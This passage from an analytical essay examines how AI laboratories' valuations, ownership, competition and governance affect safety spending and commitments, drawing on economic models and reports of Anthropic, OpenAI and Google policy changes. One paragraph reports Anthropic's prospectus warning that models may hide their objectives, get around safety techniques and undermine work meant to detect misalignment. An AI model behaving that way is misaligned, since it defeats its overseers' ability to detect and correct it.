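An invented example, which comes from none of these papers, shows where a valuation could affect the choice. A laboratory picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1, while its rivals' behavior stays fixed. With no safety, it has a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. With complete safety, it has a 30% chance of winning and no chance of disaster. If the prize is worth W, its payoff is

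(0.5 − 0.2s) × [1 − 0.4(1 − s)] × W − any direct cost of safety

With no direct cost, this equals W × (0.30 + 0.08s − 0.08s²), which is highest when s is 0.5, whatever the size of the prize W. A prize of $10 trillion therefore leads to the same choice as a prize of $10 billion.

Now suppose that safety also costs money, in staff and computing power, and that the cost is 0.04s however large the prize is. The best choice becomes s = 0.5 − 0.25/W, so a more valuable prize makes the laboratory more careful. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

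| Assumption | Best level of safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No direct cost, any W | 0.50 | 20% |
| Direct cost of 0.04s, W = 1 | 0.25 | 30% |
| Direct cost of 0.04s, W = 2 | 0.375 | 25% |
| Cost of 0.04s × W, any W | 0.25 | 30% |
| No direct cost, but owners sell before half of the disaster risk shows in the price | 0 | 40% |
| No direct cost, but a new rival lowers the chance of winning with no safety to one in three | 0.08 | 37% |
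| No direct cost, but complete safety lowers the chance of winning by only 10 points | 1 | 0% |

In the first case, a laboratory that chose no safety would lose only about 6% of its expected payoff, although the chance of disaster would double. Choosing complete safety would reduce the payoff by the same amount. This figure depends on the invented numbers, but payoffs often change little near the best choice. Managers' own convictions could then matter more than financial incentives, and a small bias in those incentives could have a large effect on safety.

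### Owners who plan to sell

An owner who will sell next year cares about a disaster in five years only if next year's buyers lower their offers because of it. In the example, the owner wants no safety at all if the sale price reflects less than about 71% of the danger. The size of the prize again makes no difference.

The resale option could affect safety through managers' pay. Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006), in *Executive compensation and short-termist behaviour in speculative markets*, studied how shareholders would pay a manager when a share price includes such an option. The best contract for shareholders may reward the short-term share price even if this reduces long-run value, so they may want the manager to neglect the long run. Such a contract encourages the manager to increase the speculative part of the price, and shareholders can then sell at that higher price.

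*Pay for Short-Term Performance* (2005), by the same economists, traces that era's executive pay scandals to the technology bubble of the late 1990s. *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) tests the theory using a removal of short-sale constraints that was not the companies' choice, and finds support for it. None of this research is about AI safety, but it applies straightforwardly. Pay tied to next year's share price rewards an impressive new model but does little to reward a test that prevents an accident several years later.

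This argument assumes that buyers cannot see how careful a laboratory is, or do not care. If they could see it and agreed about the danger, they would pay less for a careless laboratory. An owner who planned to sell immediately would then choose the same level of safety as one who planned never to sell. Outsiders can check a laboratory's revenue far more easily than the quality of its safety work, so buyers probably overlook part of the danger.

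Share prices can also be high because investors are patient and accept a low return, which gives them more reason to protect distant profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose technology becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. The companies can race, or slow down and let safety research catch up. They are more likely to slow down when the discount rate is lower, the risk of disaster is greater or safety research progresses faster. A valuation of $1.5 trillion could therefore favour caution if it reflects patience, or racing if it reflects hopes of a quick resale.

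### Owners who expect no disaster

Miller's argument applies to beliefs about danger as well as revenue. Suppose two investors agree that a laboratory will be worth $2 trillion if nothing goes wrong. One sees a 5% chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, and the other sees a 30% chance. They value the company at $1.9 trillion and $1.4 trillion, so under Miller's conditions the less worried investor will end up owning it. Shareholders who underestimate the danger by half want the same level of safety as shareholders who judge it correctly but plan to sell before half of it becomes apparent.

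This selection may be weak for AI, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to expect both more revenue and more danger. The investors most optimistic about revenue could include people who are very worried about safety. It is also unclear how much influence shareholders have over safety decisions, since founders or special governance arrangements may limit their power.

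### Harms that fall on other people

Even patient, well-informed owners have too little reason to prevent a disaster that mostly hurts others. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, consider companies that can release an AI system now or test it first. A company makes a profit if the system is safe, and if it is unsafe, the company pays only part of the damage. With no competitors, its incentives match society's when

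(total harm − the company's liability) / the company's liability = customers' gains / the company's profit

If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, for example, the company receives a quarter of the benefits, so it should be liable for a quarter of the harm. Liability for all of the harm would make it too cautious.

Competition can undo this balance. If the first company to release its system wins a larger share of the market, both may release too early, even when their combined profits would be higher if they waited. In some cases, each rushes only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. Conversely, if testing before release is unreliable and both systems carry similar risks, each company may wait to see what goes wrong with the other's system.

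A high valuation could make owners take harms to others more seriously, because they have more to lose. A company worth $50 billion could cover at most 5% of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, while a company worth $1.5 trillion could in principle pay for all of it. This works only if courts or regulators would make the company pay, and no payment could compensate for human extinction.

The prospect of a disaster that would destroy every laboratory, whoever caused it, may not discourage racing even when owners understand the danger. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared loss cancels out when each competitor compares moving first with moving second. This reasoning fits best when a laboratory expects a rival to build the same dangerous system anyway. It does not hold in general, because slowing down can still lower the total risk, as it does in Gan's model.

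### More laboratories in the race

High prices may also bring new competitors into the race. Investors willing to fund one expensive laboratory with large losses may fund others. In the invented example, a new rival lowers the laboratory's best level of safety from 0.5 to 0.08, because the laboratory has less chance of winning and so less to lose. But this assumes that cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as many percentage points as before. If that gain shrank in the same proportion as its chance of winning, the best level would stay at 0.5.

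Most models nevertheless imply that extra laboratories increase the danger. In Gan's main case, the chance of disaster is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing a fixed amount of resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. With enough competitors, companies race even though the expected value of succeeding is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

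None of these models shows that high share prices bring in new laboratories. High prices could even keep some out, if a rich leader can hire the best researchers and reserve scarce chips. But more entry is the more likely result, given the findings on venture capital that link plentiful money to riskier start-ups.

### How cheap capital could improve safety

Safety work costs money, and a company short of money may cut work that won't bring in revenue soon. Cheap capital relieves that pressure. The best evidence for this argument comes from outside AI. In *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman found that during the internet bubble, the social responsibility scores of companies that had been short of money temporarily rose relative to those of richer companies. More generally, when a company's own shares became more expensive, its score rose more if it was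 short of money.

This evidence is useful because it separates the effect of money from the possibility that responsible companies earn more. But a company can usually behave responsibly in this way and still keep up with competitors, which may not be true if it holds back a powerful model. A company may well give more to charity during a boom and still release its products too early.

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings advanced AI sooner. When there are few companies, it can also make that AI safer, because each has enough to spend on both speed and safety. Above a critical number of companies, extra resources increase the danger. Cheap capital is therefore more likely to improve safety if it goes to a few existing laboratories than if it pays for new ones.

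Some of the benefit of better safety research may disappear because laboratories speed up when they are safer. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive. The chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept to their old speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. One well-funded laboratory also cannot reduce the danger much by slowing down alone. If it nearly stops capability research, its two rivals slow down somewhat, but the danger falls by only about a quarter as much as if all three nearly stopped.

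Customers could give laboratories another reason to be careful. A bank may refuse to use a model that leaks data or ignores instructions, so the safer laboratory could win more business. In the example, halving the competitive disadvantage of safety is enough to make complete safety the best choice. But customers mainly reward safety they can see and benefit from. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would hurt everyone equally, and there is little direct evidence that they do.

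### Which assumptions fit today's laboratories?

Whether cheap capital helps safety depends largely on whether safety requires money or time. A laboratory worth $1.5 trillion can afford far more staff and testing equipment than a start-up can. But losing a month's lead is a bigger sacrifice when the prize is larger, which is why doubling W makes no difference in the example when the cost of safety grows with W. The same applies to scarce computing power, because using it for safety means giving up valuable research or sales. Extra money should therefore improve safety most at laboratories that are short of it, and do little at a rich laboratory whose main sacrifice would be delay.

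Owners of AI laboratories have different time horizons. Many Anthropic employees can sell their shares soon, while Amazon and Google may not want to sell. Alphabet's shareholders have much to lose from a disaster even if Google DeepMind does not win the race, because they also own the advertising business. Short horizons are probably a bigger danger at laboratories that have recently listed or will soon list, especially if pay depends on the share price over the next year or two.

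The market does not yet look winner-take-all, since Anthropic and OpenAI are both growing fast and some customers have switched to open-source models. In such a market, a laboratory can survive losing the lead for a few months, so the pressure to race should be moderate. That could change if AI begins to automate AI research. Choi and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the laboratory with the best internal models builds the next generation faster and pulls further ahead.

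Investors who expect this loop are likely to value the leading laboratory very highly, and managers who expect it have a strong reason to race at any share price. High share prices and racing could then occur together because the same belief causes both. A lower share price would slow such a laboratory mainly by leaving it less money to spend, and would not make its managers more willing to wait.

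## Have safety commitments held as valuations rose?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all loosened some of their safety commitments since 2023, while their valuations have kept rising. The timing of these changes fits competition between laboratories better than any one company's valuation, although investors' money also funds that competition. Outside shareholders have little power to make any of these companies release a model sooner, but many of the people who decide on releases own a large number of shares.

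### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised to strengthen its safeguards as its models became more capable, and to pause training more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind. Investors valued the company at around $4 billion at the time, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an article in an engineer's newsletter, techtrenches.dev.

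The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed for looser restrictions in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By October 2024, Anthropic's valuation had risen to about $18 billion. In version 2.0, from that month, the company added that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capability without them, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

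In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the promise to pause with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", published goals against which the company grades itself. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, subject to outside review (Anthropic, 2026). Time reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Earlier in February, Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $380 billion.

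Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." In its announcement, Anthropic justified the new version by saying that tests were too imprecise to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone.

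Kaplan is partly right, because in Gan's model a laboratory that slows down alone reduces the danger only a little. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are moving fast, so one that lapses under those conditions offers little protection.

Some obligations remain whatever Anthropic decides. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

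Anthropic has also kept some commitments that cost it sales, which is evidence against the idea that a high valuation makes a company abandon every costly principle. In February 2026, the same month as version 3.0, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the military use them for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the continuing court case. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos, a model that could find thousands of unknown security flaws, only to selected organisations. The restriction did not fully work, because an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, but Anthropic still gave up sales to everyone else.

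Version 3.0 may soon be tested too, because Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Rijo reports that meeting this definition would trigger extra safety rules.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its most specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised computing power. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote on leaving that safety had become a lower priority than new products. Between the promise and the break-up, OpenAI's valuation roughly tripled to $86 billion.

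OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, sets out which safeguards a model needs before release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would have to keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

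Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The company has since added dangers to the list it monitors, including harmful manipulation, which makes the policy stricter in that respect. But in the February 2025 version, Google said its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

| Date | Company | Change | Valuation at the time |
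|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | $4 billion |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower safeguards if a competitor lacks them | About $18 billion |
| February 2025 | Google | May not adopt safeguards if others don't | Over $2 trillion (Alphabet) |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust safeguards if a competitor lacks them | $300 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replaces the promise to pause with published goals | $380 billion |

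### How much computing power goes to safety?

Published figures on safety spending are too sparse to show a trend. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research done by AI used about twice as much. Anthropic has given no earlier figure for safety work to compare with this one.

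This 6% doesn't show that Anthropic cares less than OpenAI, which promised 20%, because OpenAI's figure was a share of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, a small fraction of what it has now, and the team apparently never got it. A share can also fall while the amount rises. If a laboratory's research computing power grew tenfold and safety's share fell from 20% to 6%, safety researchers would still have three times as much as before. Whether that is enough depends on how much harder it has become to make the models safe.

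The best public figures for Google DeepMind are about staff. In August 2024, members of its main team for AGI safety and alignment wrote that the team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. They did not compare this with the growth of the rest of the company.

### Could rising valuations be the cause?

The dates alone cannot show that valuations caused any of these changes. AI valuations have mostly risen since 2023, so almost anything a laboratory did later happened at a higher valuation. For this reason, the newsletter that matched Anthropic's policies to its funding rounds makes no claim about cause.

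Other things changed as valuations rose. Models became much more capable, so a pause would lose a laboratory more sales, and the required safeguards became harder to build. More laboratories reached the frontier. The American government became less interested in regulating AI, so a laboratory that paused could no longer expect a law to make its rivals pause too.

The table suggests that rivalry led the companies to loosen their commitments. Within seven months, Anthropic (then worth about $18 billion), Google (over $2 trillion) and OpenAI ($300 billion) all added a clause that let them relax their safety commitments if others did. If each company's own valuation had driven the change, Alphabet should have weakened its policy long before Anthropic, or the clauses should have differed more. The companies may also have copied one another, which would be another effect of competition rather than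 of share prices.

Valuations could still have mattered indirectly. Kaplan's reason was that competitors were "blazing ahead", which they could do partly because investors had given them tens of billions of dollars. On this account, the high valuation of OpenAI or xAI put more pressure on Anthropic's policy than Anthropic's own valuation did. This seems the most plausible way that optimistic prices could have weakened safety commitments, but the evidence is circumstantial.

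### What Anthropic told investors

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic is unusually frank about danger, stating that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people within the company share this concern. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that one of the 18 risks in the summary is that the models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways".

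Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it, because its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

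Anthropic told investors that its Frontier Red Team examines each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company decides case by case whether to delay a release, restrict access or keep a model from general use. But Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, concludes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the whole industry does. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

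These statements are compatible. They show that Anthropic is prepared to hold back a particular model that looks dangerous, but not to fall behind by going slower than everyone else in general. In most of the models of racing, much of the danger comes from this general pace.

Commentators disagreed about what the warnings meant. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. Reuters reporters, in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, stressed how well Anthropic had protected itself from investors so that it could pursue what it considers best for humanity. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing treats harms to other people only as possible costs to Anthropic. The company also lists its own public statements about risk as a danger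 to itself, since opponents might use them against it in court.

Chakravorti's observation is accurate, but a prospectus is supposed to cover risks to investors. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk that the company left out. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of how much it cares. The list may still be useful because it tells buyers that Anthropic might withhold a model. If Anthropic later does so, they can't say that it misled them.

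### What would a missed revenue target cost?

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a practical test of safety commitments. Suppose the safety team wants more time to test a new model, but customers are waiting for it, the company has already reserved the computing power to run it, and a delay would make the company miss its revenue target. Sharma asks who can insist on the delay, even if the chief executive objects.

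Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If a delay wiped out an increase of that size for one quarter, the company would lose revenue equal to about 2% of its cash, which is about $250 billion, and could easily survive.

The effect on the share price depends on how investors interpret the delay. If they expect everything to happen three months later than planned, and they require a return of 10% a year, the company is worth about 2.4% less, or $35 billion at the offer valuation of $1.5 trillion. But if they keep valuing Anthropic at 22 times its annualised revenue, the valuation falls by $5.4 billion × 4 × 22, or about $475 billion, which is nearly a third. An investor planning to sell that quarter could therefore lose far more from the delay than a long-term owner.

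A missed target could also affect Anthropic's funding. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version, so outsiders can't tell whether one delayed model would be enough to miss them. Other contracts would make a pause easier. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for chips, with the 9% interest added to the debt. Anthropic would not need cash for that rent during a delay, but it would owe more afterwards.

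### Who could insist on a delay at Anthropic?

Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. This is a sensible place for an extra check, because a company in a race can always make that argument. But an executive who wants to avoid the check can argue instead that the model is safe enough.

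**Public benefit status.** Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors can therefore defend a costly delay in court, but they could probably also defend going ahead, because the law does not fix how to weigh these interests. Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock can sue over this balance, but members of the public cannot. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five goals, starting with solving the technical problems of AI safety. Chakravorti objects that such reports describe effort rather than results.

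Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. That could be good for safety, because investors who have already allowed for delays have less reason to sell when one happens.

Through a special share, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, four out of seven according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they are better placed than anyone else there to accept a missed target.

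The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the trust's four seats was vacant in early October, so its three directors could only tie with the other three, and the chief executive had the casting vote. Electing directors is also a slow way to stop a release, since a new board might take office after the model is on sale. The trustees are not necessarily specialists in AI safety either. The chair, Neil Shah, works in global health, and the newest trustee, Chris Stubbs, is an astrophysicist, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

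The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both for the board. Narasimhan comes from an industry in which regulators can reject products and safety trials routinely delay them.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of the company's five classes of common stock is for sale. A hedge fund that bought every share on offer could not replace the board or force a release. After most of the founders have left and the special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not remove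 them all at once.

The founders' control prevents investors from overturning a cautious decision, but it doesn't ensure that the founders will make one. They still own ordinary shares, and some sold part of their holdings in the listing. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. They have the most to lose from a lower share price, while the trustees are the only people with nothing to lose. Many of the founders and employees presumably joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, so they may not vote like ordinary shareholders, but nobody can know until a delay threatens a large part of their wealth.

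**Enforcement by outsiders.** If Anthropic ignored the rules of the trust, few outside shareholders could enforce them. Sharma reports that an investor or group needs at least 10% of the relevant voting shares, held for a year before suing and throughout the case. Even if Amazon's and Google's stakes carried no votes and were excluded, 10% of the remaining shares would be worth nearly $80 billion at the offer price. That is most of what the public bought in the offer, and nobody who bought then could qualify before November 2027. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, but two of these three may be the parties that broke it.

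Anthropic's structure passes the part of the test that concerns outside investors, but it is much less certain to pass if the founders themselves want to release the model.

### Control at OpenAI, Alphabet and SpaceX

OpenAI's protections are the strongest on paper. Under its October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

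But such control has already failed at OpenAI. In November 2023, its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Employees had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's conduct also mattered, and the dispute was not about delaying a particular model. This is still the clearest case of a board that had the legal power to act but could not use it against staff with valuable shares.

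Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Alphabet has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had refused. Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX.

| Company | Who can insist on a delay | How well it could afford one | Main weakness |
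|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive, board, and in some cases the trust | Well, with about $250 billion in cash | Founders and employees can overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The foundation's safety committee | Badly, since it lost $10.9 billion in a quarter | Staff and investors may revolt, and the foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares |
| Alphabet | Management and the founders | Very well, from advertising profits | No separate body protects safety |
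| SpaceX | Musk | Fairly well, from its other businesses | Everything depends on one person |

The company with the strictest rules is therefore the one that would suffer most financially from applying them. A delay just before a funding round would hurt OpenAI far more than a delay would hurt Alphabet, which could miss a target for AI revenue without most of its shareholders noticing. Alphabet's managers have the most freedom to be careful, although they have the least formal obligation to be.

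### Paying for a pause in advance

Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, the finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would cost. The estimate would cover continuing computing bills, commitments to customers, and the effects on cash and staff pay. The board could then set aside enough money. It should also decide in advance who can order a pause, what evidence would justify one, and what happens to managers who ignore it.

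A cash reserve to fund a pause would help OpenAI more than Anthropic, for which money is hardly the obstacle. At its third-quarter rate of loss, OpenAI would need about $11 billion, or 9% of what it raised in March, to survive 90 days without growth. Someone other than management, such as the foundation, would have to control the reserve, or management would end up spending it on chips in the next shortage. The reserve would cover a company's bills during a pause but would not restore any lead the company lost.

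### Changing how staff are paid

Slower-vesting pay would give employees their shares later, or stop them from selling for some years. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried proposed something similar for executives in general in *Paying for Long-Term Performance* (2010). Either change would address the problem of owners who expect to sell before a danger becomes apparent.

How much a longer wait before employees can sell their shares would help depends on how long dangers stay hidden. If a careless decision has the same chance of coming to light each year, and an even chance of doing so within five years, an employee who sells after one year has only a 13% chance of still holding the shares when it does. The chance is 43% with a four-year wait and 75% with a ten-year wait. Most pay schemes are closer to the short end of this range, and Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares as soon as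 trading began.

If only one laboratory adopted ten-year vesting, it would probably lose researchers to rivals that pay sooner. Slow vesting also ties employees' wealth to the company for longer, which could make them more eager for it to beat its rivals. Paying more in cash would avoid this, but only profitable companies can afford it for long.

Anthropic plans to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the initial 5% would be worth $75 billion. If the company's value then rose by half, to $2.25 trillion, the fund could own 7%, worth about $158 billion. The money could do a lot of good, but the plan also gives people who care mainly about Anthropic's mission more reason to want a higher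 share price.

### Letting outsiders in

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory for an outside organisation, could show investors how careful the laboratory is. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

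If such reports appeared before a release and investors read them, even owners who planned to sell soon would have a reason to care about safety. But the evaluators cannot block a model's release, and investors may not mind a danger that falls mainly on other people. Companies also grant access voluntarily, so an evaluator who fears losing it may soften a report even if the company cannot veto it.

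### A mandatory wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed making several of these measures compulsory. American law would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators on site. The government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a laboratory would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

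A common rule would remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own promise, because competitors would have to wait too. It would also protect managers from shareholders, since a company that misses a target while all its rivals are waiting does not look badly run. The wait applies to using a model for AI research, so the laboratory could still sell the model in the meantime and might lose little near-term revenue.

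The plan would have less effect on laboratories outside the United States. If American companies waited 90 days between generations and Chinese companies did not, the American lead would shrink, and Congress might come under pressure to repeal the rule just when it began to matter. It is also unknown whether 90 days is long enough to find a serious flaw. The wait would help most if evaluators could use it to test the model and someone had the power to extend it.

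Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The term describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei runs a leading laboratory and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX had supported an earlier call to slow down. A law that made it harder for rivals to catch up with these four companies would be worth a lot to their shareholders.

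Sacks's objection is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Risk assessments and on-site evaluators cost about the same whether a company is large or small, so they burden new competitors most. The mandatory wait helps competitors by holding back whichever company has the strongest model and giving the others time to catch up. Congress could answer much of the objection by applying the expensive requirements only to developers of the most capable models, so that a start-up would not face them until its own models were nearly that capable.

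## What would a fall in AI share prices do to safety work?

A large and lasting fall in the share prices of AI companies would probably reduce spending on safety. It would also slow the training of more capable models, so the danger could fall even as safety budgets shrank. If laboratories could still raise money, little would change at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. But if both investors and lenders stopped funding the industry, weaker companies would be under strong pressure to cut work that did not bring in revenue, such as long-term safety research.

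### How often do booms end in a crash?

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, looked for American industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012. In 21 of them, the industry's shares then crashed, which the study defines as a loss of 40% or more from any point in the next two years. They repeated the exercise abroad and with other thresholds:

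| Rise over two years, also after subtracting the market's return | American cases | Proportion that crashed | Foreign cases | Proportion that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | | 14% | | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |

An investor who bought the 40 American industries whose share prices doubled, each just after it doubled, would have broken even over the next two years, on average. The industries that crashed lost 42%, and the others gained 46%. Those that crashed usually rose first, by another 30% on average, which helps explain why pessimists find it so hard to profit even when they correctly predict a crash.

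The American sample is smaller than it looks, because the 21 crashes come from only about eight periods. Four of the industries had doubled by 1928 or 1929, and five by 1999 or 2000.

It is also hard to say whether AI meets the test, because an industry this large pulls up the market it has to beat. Suppose that AI companies start as 40% of the market and rise by 150% while everything else rises by 10%. The market then rises by 66%, so AI has beaten it by only 84 percentage points and does not count as a boom.

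Some features of a boom made a crash more likely, including rising volatility, many companies selling new shares, and younger companies outperforming older ones. The first two describe AI in 2026 quite well. Fast sales growth did not distinguish the American booms that crashed from those that did not, so the laboratories' revenue growth is less reassuring than it seems. It seems reasonable to put the chance that AI shares lose 40% within two years at between one in three and one in two, though this estimate is based on only eight periods.

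### The fall of autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. Nvidia lost 47.5% of its value and the Nasdaq index lost 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. Investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off, lenders had become more cautious, and voters had just backed moratoriums on new data centres. But Nvidia also had its own problems, including the departure of its chief executive and an investigation into its accounting.

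Nvidia's shares rose 33% on 23 November, when it reinstated Jensen Huang. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, calculated that the companies in the S&P 500, the index of America's 500 largest listed companies, regained about $3 trillion that day of the roughly $8 trillion they had lost. By 1 December the index was 5.3% below its record and Nvidia about 34% below, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Prices dropped again on 4 December. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) mentions a possible delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing and doubts about OpenAI's revenue targets.

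Nvidia was already about a third below its record at the start of the week Anthropic listed, and Anthropic still raised $119.5 billion. This fall was too brief and too concentrated in one company to count as a correction, but it shows that a laboratory can raise money while AI shares are falling.

### What companies do about safety when money is short

AI laboratories have not yet been through a long slump, so the best evidence comes from other industries, where companies under financial pressure usually become somewhat less safe.

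Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) covers 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines later had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was clearest among the smaller airlines. This was true even though a crash badly damages an airline's business and regulators inspect its planes.

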